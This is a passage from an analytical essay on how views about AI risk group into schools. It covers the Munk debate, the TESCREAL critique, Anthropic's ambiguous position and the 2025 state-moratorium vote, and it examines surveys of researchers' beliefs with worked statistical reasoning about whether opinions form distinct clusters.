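Pessimists have a good reply to the whole school. Declining to discuss extinction doesn't make its probability zero, and if it happened it would kill the poor along with everyone else. Someone who does nothing to prevent it is acting as if the risk were negligible or nothing would reduce it. A present-harm critic can answer that known injuries deserve priority over uncertain ones, or that audits and liability would help with both. Either answer is reasonable, but the first depends on how likely extinction is, which the critic declined to estimate. Oldenburg and Papyshev also criticize some scholars for describing injustice as so deeply built into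 AI that regulation appears futile, even though the school generally supports regulation and has influenced the European Union's AI Act.

### The Munk Debate

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series, held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, the forum post with the three-sided map, describes the two sceptics' different reasons. LeCun talked about AI's vast potential and treated its dangers as engineering problems that people would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence in the near term and thought disinformation and lost jobs mattered more.

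LeCun and Mitchell take the same position on the debate's question, but knowing this wouldn't help anyone predict their other opinions. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* describes a hypothetical second debate, on whether too much regulation is a greater danger than too little. LeCun would say yes, while Mitchell would probably join Bengio in saying no.

A determined mapmaker could still save the line by putting Mitchell between Bengio and LeCun. A cut on one side of her then separates Bengio from the other two, and a cut on the other side separates LeCun. The price is that Mitchell looks like someone half as worried about extinction as Bengio, when in fact she worries about other things. (The post's writer later heard her concede in an interview that existential risk was possible but a lower priority.)

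If Bengio and LeCun both said yes to a third question and Mitchell said no, the three would no longer fit on a line with Mitchell in the middle, because a single cut cannot separate the middle person from both ends. The post proposes asking whether AGI is likely within five years, and predicts that doomers and boosters would say yes while realists, its name for Mitchell's group, would say no. This works for the three ideal types but less well for the actual debaters, since LeCun doubts that current methods will produce human-level AI and would probably vote with Mitchell again.

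## Why one person or organisation fits several schools

LeCun and Mitchell gave the same answer at the Munk Debate for different reasons. People with nearly the same reasons can also end up in opposed schools. Some of the overlap between schools comes from shared premises, and some from their founders' common history. A person's job can also place them in one school while their beliefs place them in another, and people who agree about very little may want the same law.

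### One disputed premise

The dominance and extinction doctrines differ mainly over whether the builders of a superintelligence can control it. Amadori and colleagues point out that both sides think nobody could contain a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Believers in dominance are more confident that engineers will solve the alignment problem in time.

Sorting people into doctrines hides how confident they are. Suppose an analyst thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years, a 90% chance of being decisive if it arrives, and a 55% chance of staying under its builders' control. She gives dominance a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.55, or about 40%, and extinction 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.45, or about 32%. The remaining 28% covers futures where neither happens. If people are sorted by the future they think most likely, she belongs under dominance. A colleague who shares all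 her figures except the chance of control, which he puts at 45%, belongs under extinction. Someone who puts that chance at 99% belongs under dominance with her, although he would worry far less about safety than she does.

Amadori and colleagues treat Aschenbrenner as a fairly clear case of dominance, but they also cite his writing on the difficulty of aligning superintelligence when they explain that many believers in dominance see a significant chance of catastrophe. Someone can consistently want democracies to win the race to superintelligence and fear superintelligence itself. Some believers in extinction also accept that the superpowers will compete for dominance, and they count this as a further reason to expect disaster, because competitors cut corners on safety.

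Because so much depends on one premise about alignment, a modest change of mind on it can move someone from "win the race" to "stop the race" even if all their other beliefs stay the same.

### The Extropian mailing list

Yudkowsky and the founders of e/acc are further apart than that, but some of their ideas have a common source in extropianism. According to the website Globaia, Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988. Extropians hoped that technology and free markets would let intelligence and human lifespans grow without limit. They called this growth "extropy", the imagined opposite of entropy, or disorder.

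Yudkowsky, now the leading voice of the pessimists, was effectively an accelerationist in the late 1990s. As a teenager in the mid-1990s, he joined the Extropians' mailing list, which also attracted Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Justen quotes Yudkowsky as declaring, around 1998, that the meaning of life for the time being was "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible". The Singularity is the point at which AI starts to improve itself and leaves human intelligence behind.

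The link to today's accelerationists is looser. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) is by a "card-carrying extropian" since the 1990s, who felt at home in e/acc because it covers what the list used to discuss, from biotechnology to mind uploading and settling space. Guillaume Verdon named his company Extropic AI. This is evidence that the two movements are similar, but it doesn't prove that Verdon got his ideas from the list.

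In January 2026 More and Yudkowsky debated AI with two other veterans of the list, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose reporter openly sides with the optimists, reports that More argued that ageing is killing everyone now alive and that AGI might prevent it. Yudkowsky answered that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to his demand for perfect safety. Vita-More said, "We've known each other for decades," and added that the four were not aligned.

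### TESCREAL and Brennan's reply

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, make the most ambitious claim about this ancestry. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they group seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to improve human beings with technology until they become more than human. Extropians were the first organised transhumanists. Singularitarians expect the Singularity. Cosmists want to spread through space and remake the universe. The remaining letters stand for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the three sub-schools that McCord puts at his pessimist pole.

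Torres explained at Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, that the acronym began as a way to save words. Whenever they mentioned Bostrom, for example, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the Singularity, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

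As Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the seven TESCREAL ideologies drive the race to build AGI, even though not everyone in the race believes in them. They find that the seven have four things in common: historical roots and overlapping communities, a belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and influence through very rich backers. Their list of wealthy figures includes Dustin Moskovitz, who pays for much of the work on AI safety, and Marc Andreessen, who regards much of that work as an obstacle.

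The paper traces these roots to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page that introduces the paper, links this tradition to AI systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their makers speak of safety and benefiting humanity.

In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres argues that pessimists and accelerationists are closely related. Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet square, with effective altruism and effective accelerationism (e/acc) about an inch apart and AI ethics about three feet from both. Torres acknowledges that longtermists and accelerationists disagree about how dangerous AGI is and whether governments should regulate it. Their final goals also differ, since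 Verdon wants civilisation to use as much energy as possible and longtermists want as much happiness, or other value, as possible. But both groups hope that intelligent life will spread through space, and would accept successors without biological bodies. Verdon has said that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things".

An inch may be the right distance between Yudkowsky and Verdon if the map measures hopes for the distant future, but it is too small if the map measures views on what governments should do about AI next year, because theirs are nearly opposite.

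In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the essayist Ozy Brennan accepts part of the TESCREAL thesis. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other only because both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine that future, and that humanity's descendants should settle the stars. In the same way, Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, which a medieval peasant would notice at once. Knowing what both sides take for granted helps an outsider follow the argument.

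Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who takes part in a conversation as believing its premises, and everyone who holds one of the seven ideologies as holding all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or colonise space. Brennan also disputes that philosophy explains why longtermists care more about AI than about climate change. Brennan argues that people who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it, and others will worry more about the climate, whatever they think of future generations.

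Even the list of shared premises fits Andreessen only loosely, given his comparison of AI with electricity.

### What a common origin proves

A common origin can explain why people share a vocabulary and know each other, but it doesn't determine what they believe now. Suppose 200 people once wrote for a mailing list, and 40 of them now argue about AGI in public, 20 on each side. Among 200 people chosen at random, there might be nobody who does. Knowing that someone was on the list would then make it much more likely that they take AGI seriously, but it wouldn't help you guess which side they are on.

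*Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) also traces cryptocurrencies and neoreactionary politics (an anti-democratic movement) to the real list. Common ancestry is therefore not enough to make people members of one school, since that school would also have to include Bitcoin.

An idea's origin also doesn't show that the idea is wrong. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, developed the statistical concept of correlation, and researchers can use it without endorsing his views on breeding. Besides tracing the ideas' origins, Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by prominent figures and document support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence they regard as scientific racism. This is direct evidence about those people, but weaker evidence for the claim that such attitudes are pervasive, because a collection of quotations can't show how many members of a community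 would agree with them.

The claim that the bundle drives the AGI race is about causes, so it needs evidence about what happened at the companies. Justen provides some for the early years, reporting that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 and that Thiel made the first major investment in the company within weeks. But the ideas that started a race need not be what keeps it going. If every transhumanist left the industry, investors seeking a return and governments seeking an advantage would still have reasons to continue. Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies.

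### Signing the warning and building the system

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building the most advanced AI systems.

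The statement made this easy because it names a priority but no action, so the signatories didn't have to agree on whether to pause, regulate or carry on with more safety research. The open letter of two months earlier was more demanding, since it called for a halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Elon Musk signed that letter, yet by the end of the year his company, xAI, was also trying to build AGI.

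The company heads who signed the warning may believe that AI is dangerous but safer in their hands. They may also feel unable to stop while their competitors continue, or find the warning useful. Gebru and Torres argue that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while evading responsibility for present harms. Accelerationists, on the opposite side of the debate, make a similar accusation when they suspect large companies of using safety to keep out small competitors.

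Anthropic is the hardest company to classify. Seven senior OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, reportedly because they didn't trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Its social ties are mostly to the AI safety camp. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, sat on its board until 2024. Sorting companies by social ties and funding therefore puts Anthropic with the pessimists, while sorting them by products puts it with OpenAI.

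Dario Amodei's own statements are just as hard to sort, because Amadori and colleagues cite him under all three of their doctrines. Under extinction, they cite his signature and his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. The estimate comes from a podcast interview at least two years old, so it may no longer be his view. Under dominance, they cite his essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek and export controls for the view that even a small lead in AI could become permanent. Under replacement, they cite his optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

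Amodei can give each of the three doctrines some probability without contradicting himself. His estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe leaves 75% for futures in which people keep control, and he can write a hopeful essay about those futures without retracting the warning.

The usual defence of building the technology despite such an estimate is that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary safety research, set standards for its competitors and warn governments in time. Governments may also listen more closely to a company that stands to lose money from what it reports.

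The harm from adding a competitor may outweigh all three benefits. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% if Anthropic didn't exist. If its research and example lower the risk by three percentage points, and the competition it creates raises it by two, the risk is 19% and the founders were right. If the sizes of the two effects are swapped, the risk is 21% and they have made things worse. People who agree that AI is extremely dangerous can disagree about the size of these effects, and nobody knows how to measure either one.

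Critics in Yudkowsky's circle call Anthropic a hypocrite. The charge is unproven if hypocrisy means professing a belief one doesn't hold, since someone can fear AI and still build it because they expect others to build it anyway. A stronger version of the criticism is that anyone who trusts themselves more than the leader can use this reasoning to justify joining the race. According to Justen, Altman and Musk started OpenAI to stop Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship". Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they distrusted it, so both companies were started by people who were worried about a competitor's AI.

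The comparison with a world where Anthropic doesn't exist also assumes that the other companies keep developing AI. MIRI wants governments to stop all the companies, and a one-point reduction looks small beside what a successful ban might achieve. A supporter of Anthropic would answer that such a ban is unlikely. Some of the company's employees have written publicly about their doubts over working there, so the dispute exists among its staff as well as with its critics.

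### From Bannon to Warren

In July 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his allies tried to pass a federal moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI. According to Justen, its opponents on the right included Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, and those on the left included the senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

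Justen calls this a "horseshoe coalition", whose two ends are the left and right of American politics. This is a different horseshoe from the one that puts doomers close to hardcore accelerationists, and most of these opponents belong to neither pole of the AI debate. Trump's populist base distrusted large technology companies before it took an interest in AI. It now worries about jobs, children's safety, and threats to religion and the traditional family, and people can hold these worries without an opinion about superintelligence.

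A vote also doesn't show a senator's reasons. One opponent of the moratorium might think that AI companies need strict rules and that state laws are better than nothing. Another might object only to Washington overruling the states. Both would vote against the moratorium, but they would disagree about a strict federal law that replaced weaker state laws. The first would welcome it, and the second would still object.

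It is also easy to read too much into the margin. The 99 senators do not all belong to one school of thought about AI, and Bannon and Greene had no vote in the Senate. The moratorium clearly had almost no defenders left by the time of the vote, but that applies only to this bill and perhaps reflects the tactics of that week.

The opposition continued after the vote. When supporters of the moratorium tried to add similar language to the annual defence bill in November, more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it, and the attempt failed. In December Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states whose rules his administration considered onerous. Bannon attacked the order even though he supports Trump.

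Brennan points out that Torres, like Yudkowsky, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky's reason is the risk of extinction, while Torres distrusts the wider ambition to transform humanity and has also called for an end to economic growth. Torres criticises Yudkowsky's willingness to enforce a treaty with military strikes, but Brennan replies that a moratorium would be hard to enforce without any threat of force.

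### Mixed cases and missing dimensions

A map can be sound even when one person or organisation fits several of its types, as Weber's example of the hereditary monarch shows. Overlap becomes a problem when two people match each type as closely as each other but act differently, for a reason the map leaves out.

Aschenbrenner passes this test. Comparing him with both the dominance and extinction schools explains why he wants democracies to win and why he fears what they might build. Ideal types can share premises, and someone unsure about the one premise on which two types disagree should resemble both.

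The Extropians' history needs no special treatment either. The mailing lists people wrote to show which camps they belonged to, but anyone can place More and Yudkowsky by their present arguments without knowing that history. The hope for a posthuman future does need special treatment, because some people still hold it and others reject it. Even accelerationists disagree about it, so a map meant to show what people want from AI needs a separate dimension for it.

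Anthropic is the clearest example of the gap. Two researchers could both put the risk of catastrophe at 15% and have the same hopes for medicine, yet one takes a job at Anthropic and the other campaigns to shut it down. Both fit the pessimist and the optimist equally well, and placing them halfway between the two wouldn't explain either one's choice. They disagree about whether the world is safer if a cautious company stays out of the race.

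Bannon and Warren both opposed the moratorium, so a scale from faster to slower puts them together. That is enough for counting votes on the bill, but it leaves out their reasons. Predicting whether they will agree on the next bill requires knowing who they think should make the rules and whom they want those rules to protect.

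## Whether beliefs about AI really form clusters

As the alliance of Bannon and Warren suggests, a person's view on one AI question can be a poor guide to their views on others. The American political scientist Philip Converse used the term *constraint* for how well one of a person's beliefs predicts the rest. His 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* compared candidates for Congress with a cross-section of the public and found considerably more constraint among the candidates. Converse thought that only a small number of thinkers work out which beliefs belong together, and that people who follow politics closely learn these combinations.

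If he was right, the schools of AI opinion should be easiest to find among people who write manifestos and go to conferences. But constraint is a matter of degree, and a population can have a lot of it without dividing into groups.

### One cloud or two

Tall people tend to be heavier, so knowing someone's height helps you guess their weight. But that doesn't mean people come in two types, tall and heavy or short and light. Most people are near the middle on both measures, and there are gradually fewer people further from the middle.

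Opinions can work the same way. Statisticians measure the connection between two beliefs with a correlation, r, which is 0 when neither helps to predict the other (at least along a straight line) and 1 when they match perfectly. Suppose views on two questions follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle. The chance that someone falls on the same side of the middle on both questions is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

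with the arcsine in radians. With no correlation this is 50%. It rises to 58% when r is 0.25 and to 67% when r is 0.5. For three beliefs, each correlated with the others at r, the chance of being on the same side on all three is

1/4 + 3·arcsin(r)/(2π),

which gives 25% with no correlation, 37% at 0.25 and 50% at 0.5.

Fewer people are consistent as the list of beliefs grows. When the correlation between beliefs is 0.5, which is high for opinion surveys, the chance of being on the same side on all n beliefs is 2/(n + 1). A third of people would therefore be consistent on five beliefs, and only a fifth on nine.

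Separate groups can produce the same correlation. For example, a population might consist of two equal-sized groups, one averaging +1 on each of two beliefs and the other −1. Within each group, the two beliefs are independent, and answers on each have a standard deviation of 1. Across the whole population, the covariance is 1 and the variance of each belief is 2, so r is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. A plot of everyone's answers on both beliefs would show two humps here and one in the previous example, but a researcher who looked only at the correlation couldn't tell the two populations apart.

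### Field's controllable tool and uncontrollable agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) makes the most direct claim to have found clusters. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 responded, about 10%. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

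Field took the statements from 42 earlier interviews in which AI experts responded to the standard arguments for existential risk. A language model extracted the experts' main objections, and Field reworded the top nine as statements for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each profession, the table gives the share who agreed and the average rating.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
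|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
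| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field then drew a network, linking two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The statements about tools, overstated risks and turning AIs off formed one cluster, which Field called the view of AI as a "controllable tool". The statements about self-preservation and about researchers' concern formed the opposing view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Preferences about speed followed the same pattern. People who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build AGI.

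These experts' beliefs show some constraint, since chance is a poor explanation for the links. The nine statements and the question about speed make 45 pairs. In a sample of this size, about one pair in 50 would reach 0.25 by chance, so Field could expect about one false link.

The paper's clusters are groups of statements, so they don't show whether there are two kinds of expert. The paper reports no formal cluster analysis, which would sort the respondents by their answers and check whether two groups fit better than one. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve and the correlation between each pair of beliefs is 0.25, a respondent would be on the same side on three beliefs only 37% of the time.

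Many respondents agreed with statements from both sides. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 77 + 43 − 100 = 20% must have agreed with both, or nearly half of those who called the risks overstated. The two answers are compatible. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and who keeps hearing 20%, can reasonably say that others exaggerate the risk and that researchers should still work on it.

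The sample may also have produced some of the correlation, because it included the fellows of one safety programme. The column for safety researchers evidently describes seven people, since every average in it is a whole number divided by seven (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example). Field's percentages for the professions fit 86 respondents rather than 111, probably because some people stopped before the end. The seven safety researchers rated "overstated" about 1.7 points lower than everyone else, and "turn off" about 1.6 points lower. In a group of 86, those gaps alone create a correlation of about 0.13 between the two statements, half of what Field required for a link, even if nobody else's answers to them are connected.

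Survey answers are also imprecise, which helps Field's case. A person may tick 3 on Monday and 4 on Thursday without changing their mind. If half the variation in each answer is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 will show up as 0.25. The experts' real beliefs may therefore be more strongly correlated than the network suggests, although removing the noise wouldn't show whether the distribution of beliefs has one peak or two.

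Field offers further evidence for distinct worldviews. Respondents read one of four passages, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a dramatic scenario by Aschenbrenner and an ordinary news story, and then rated the statements again. Their answers hardly changed, whichever passage they read. This fits two entrenched groups, but also a single range of opinion in which people don't abandon their views after reading one passage. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

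The paper also links beliefs to knowledge. People who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think the risks were overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the safety literature. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers and would have been too weak to count as a link in the network. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Converse would have expected a connection either way, because people who follow a debate learn which beliefs its participants combine.

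### Optimists who take extinction seriously

The AI Impacts surveys are much larger. The research group has run them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the views of the 2023 round's 2,778 respondents, all researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people, from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. A researcher who answered 30, 35, 15, 10 and 10 would count as a net optimist in the survey, with 65% on good outcomes and 20% on bad ones, even though she gave a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction.

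About 68% of respondents were net optimists, and 48% of those gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so about a third of all respondents were optimists who took the possibility of disaster seriously. Among net pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. IFLScience quoted the researchers' conclusion that most people put some weight on both extremes.

A map with a pessimist pole and an optimist pole has to divide these same researchers. The result is strong evidence against treating the poles as two halves of the profession, though it doesn't show that they are useless as a scale.

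These figures are three years old. AI Impacts conducted the latest round in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, has no new count of worried optimists but gives other results from 1,580 researchers. Their median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more.

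AI Impacts also asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Of the respondents, 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current speed, and 34% slower. This even split doesn't show that the profession is divided into factions, because a single bell curve can also be cut into three nearly equal parts, and the people just on either side of each cut will hardly differ.

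If similar people answered both questions, at least 51 + 63 − 100 = 14% of researchers gave extinction-level outcomes a chance of 10% or more and still preferred the current speed or a faster one. The true share could be far higher. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may therefore have shifted, although different questions could explain some of the gap.

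The divide between existential pessimists and critics of present harms also looks less sharp in these answers. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals, so at least 29% must have held both concerns. Yet Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in response to an open-ended question. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about present harms, so she could belong to both groups.

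The results of all these surveys depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Someone who pooled the two samples might well see two peaks, but the size of each would depend on how many people from that group were surveyed. AI Impacts avoids this problem by choosing its sample by publication record, but only about 10% of those it invited replied, and it thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

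### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for clusters in who publishes with whom, rather than in people's stated opinions. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

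Roytburg and Miller classified authors as pure safety if their papers matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if their papers matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking people who had written together. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people from the same field.

The division is real, since 83.1% of ties stayed within one field, and only about half would have if authors in the two fields had chosen partners without regard to field. However, 51% of authors in the network were mixed, and the 83.1% figure doesn't seem to count them as a separate group. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their ties within safety, and ethics researchers had 68.2% within ethics. Those two percentages yield exactly 83.1% overall if every tie is safety with safety, ethics with ethics, or safety with ethics. The calculation must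 therefore have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a field. If it left them out, the finding describes only the more specialised half of the network.

The study's claims about distance need similar care. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with the 21.5% they would have expected if the labels had been random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected this closely, compared with 23.6% within safety. By this measure, an ethics researcher is typically slightly closer to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, perhaps because ethics research consists of many small groups.

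A few people connect the two fields. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, roughly 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of such paths, because most co-authorship networks depend on a few very well-connected people. Only the remaining five percentage points are related to the split between safety and ethics.

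The network measures camps, or something close to them, rather than schools. The safety keywords include "existential risk", but also "jailbreaking" and "out-of-distribution", which refers to how a system copes with data unlike its training data. Someone who spends her career on that last problem counts as a safety researcher even if she dismisses the risk of extinction. People also choose co-authors because they share a laboratory, a grant or a technique, so whether two researchers write together may have little to do with whether they agree about p(doom).

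Where AI researchers work might divide their beliefs more sharply than what they study. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about whether it would lead to explosive growth, and academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading AI companies. Beliefs did vary with workplace in this group, but 25 interviews are too few to establish how closely the two are linked.

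### Risks that go together

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. Each expert also picked the three risks that concerned them most for the next five years.

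The experts each chose three of 24 risks, and the most frequently chosen were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If they had picked at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as dispersion rather than consensus. The votes also rule out two equal groups that each agreed on a different list of three, because six risks would then have received 50% each and the other 18 none. Looser groups remain possible, since members of a group could agree that misuse is the main problem and still split their votes among several kinds of misuse.

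The panel's estimates cross the boundary between present and future harms. Even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the experts on average gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Dangerous AI capabilities were among the five, but so were inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. (A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.)

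Experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities without new precautions was 21.5%. Everyone might have answered about 20%, or half the panel might have answered nearly zero and the other half about 43%. Telling these cases apart would require the individual answers. Even with those answers, the study's design makes clusters of people hard to find. Experts rated the severity of risks only in areas they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one, and a specialist in discrimination and a specialist in misaligned AI may not have rated any of the same risks. Seeing other people's answers may also have made the experts' answers more alike.

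An older survey, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), reports clusters of risks rather than of people. In it, 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, and risks counted as a cluster when their ratings correlated above 0.5. For instance, people who expected one kind of catastrophe to be severe tended to expect the same of others. Like Field's clusters, these are groups of questionnaire items, and they could appear even if the population didn't divide into groups.

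When judging how likely the risks were, voters showed more of these connections than experts did. Voters linked misuse to political and economic trouble, and those to catastrophe, while experts mostly treated the likelihoods as separate. Converse found the opposite pattern, with candidates' beliefs more connected than citizens'. Voters may really believe the risks of AI are connected. But some people rate every risk high and others rate every risk low, and this habit alone will make every pair of risks correlate. Experts may do this less because they know how the risks differ.

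### Looking for groups in the public

Most comparisons of public opinion start with groups the researcher has already chosen, so they can show whether those groups differ but can't discover new ones. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 American adults with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential figures talked more about regulation. Academics and younger figures were closer to the public than older figures were. Women and people of colour on the list often differed from those in the public sample, so demographic group was a weak guide to opinion.

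Some methods derive groups from people's answers. Moreira and colleagues mention Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's statements, which helped identify distinct opinion groups among people deciding how a chatbot should behave. But many automatic grouping procedures produce as many groups as the analyst requests, even when the data contain no distinct clusters. For example, a procedure set to produce two groups from people's heights will separate the tall from the short.

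*Latent class analysis* is a more careful method. The analyst assumes that the population contains some number of hidden groups, each with its own probability of saying yes to each question, and that within a group, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. A computer finds the group sizes and probabilities that best fit the answers. The analyst repeats this for one group, two, three and so on, and penalises models with more groups, because adding groups always improves the fit.

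Suppose 1,000 adults say whether AI worries them and whether they want it to slow down. In one hidden group of 500, each person has an 80% chance of answering yes to each question. In the other 500, the chance is 20%. On average, 340 people will say yes twice, 340 will say no twice, and 320 will give one of each. A single population in which both attitudes follow a bell curve, with a correlation of about 0.54 between them, would produce the same numbers.

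A third question of the same kind doesn't help tell the two populations apart, because 52% of people would give the same answer to all three questions in either one. With a fourth question, 41% would give the same answer to all four in the population with two groups, compared with 42% in the population where people differ only by degree. A survey of 1,000 people could easily miss that gap. So a finding that the public contains two, four or five "segments" means little until the analyst has also tried a model in which people differ only by degree. More questions help, and so do scales with more than two answers, which can show whether few or no people hold views in the middle.

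*Q methodology* is better suited to identifying the viewpoints. A researcher gives each participant the same 40 or so statements about AI to arrange on a grid from "most disagree" to "most agree". The grid has only a few places at each end, so participants can't strongly agree with everything. The researcher then correlates the people instead of the statements, and looks for groups who arranged the statements alike. A weighted average of each group's arrangements gives a model of its shared viewpoint, rather like an ideal type.

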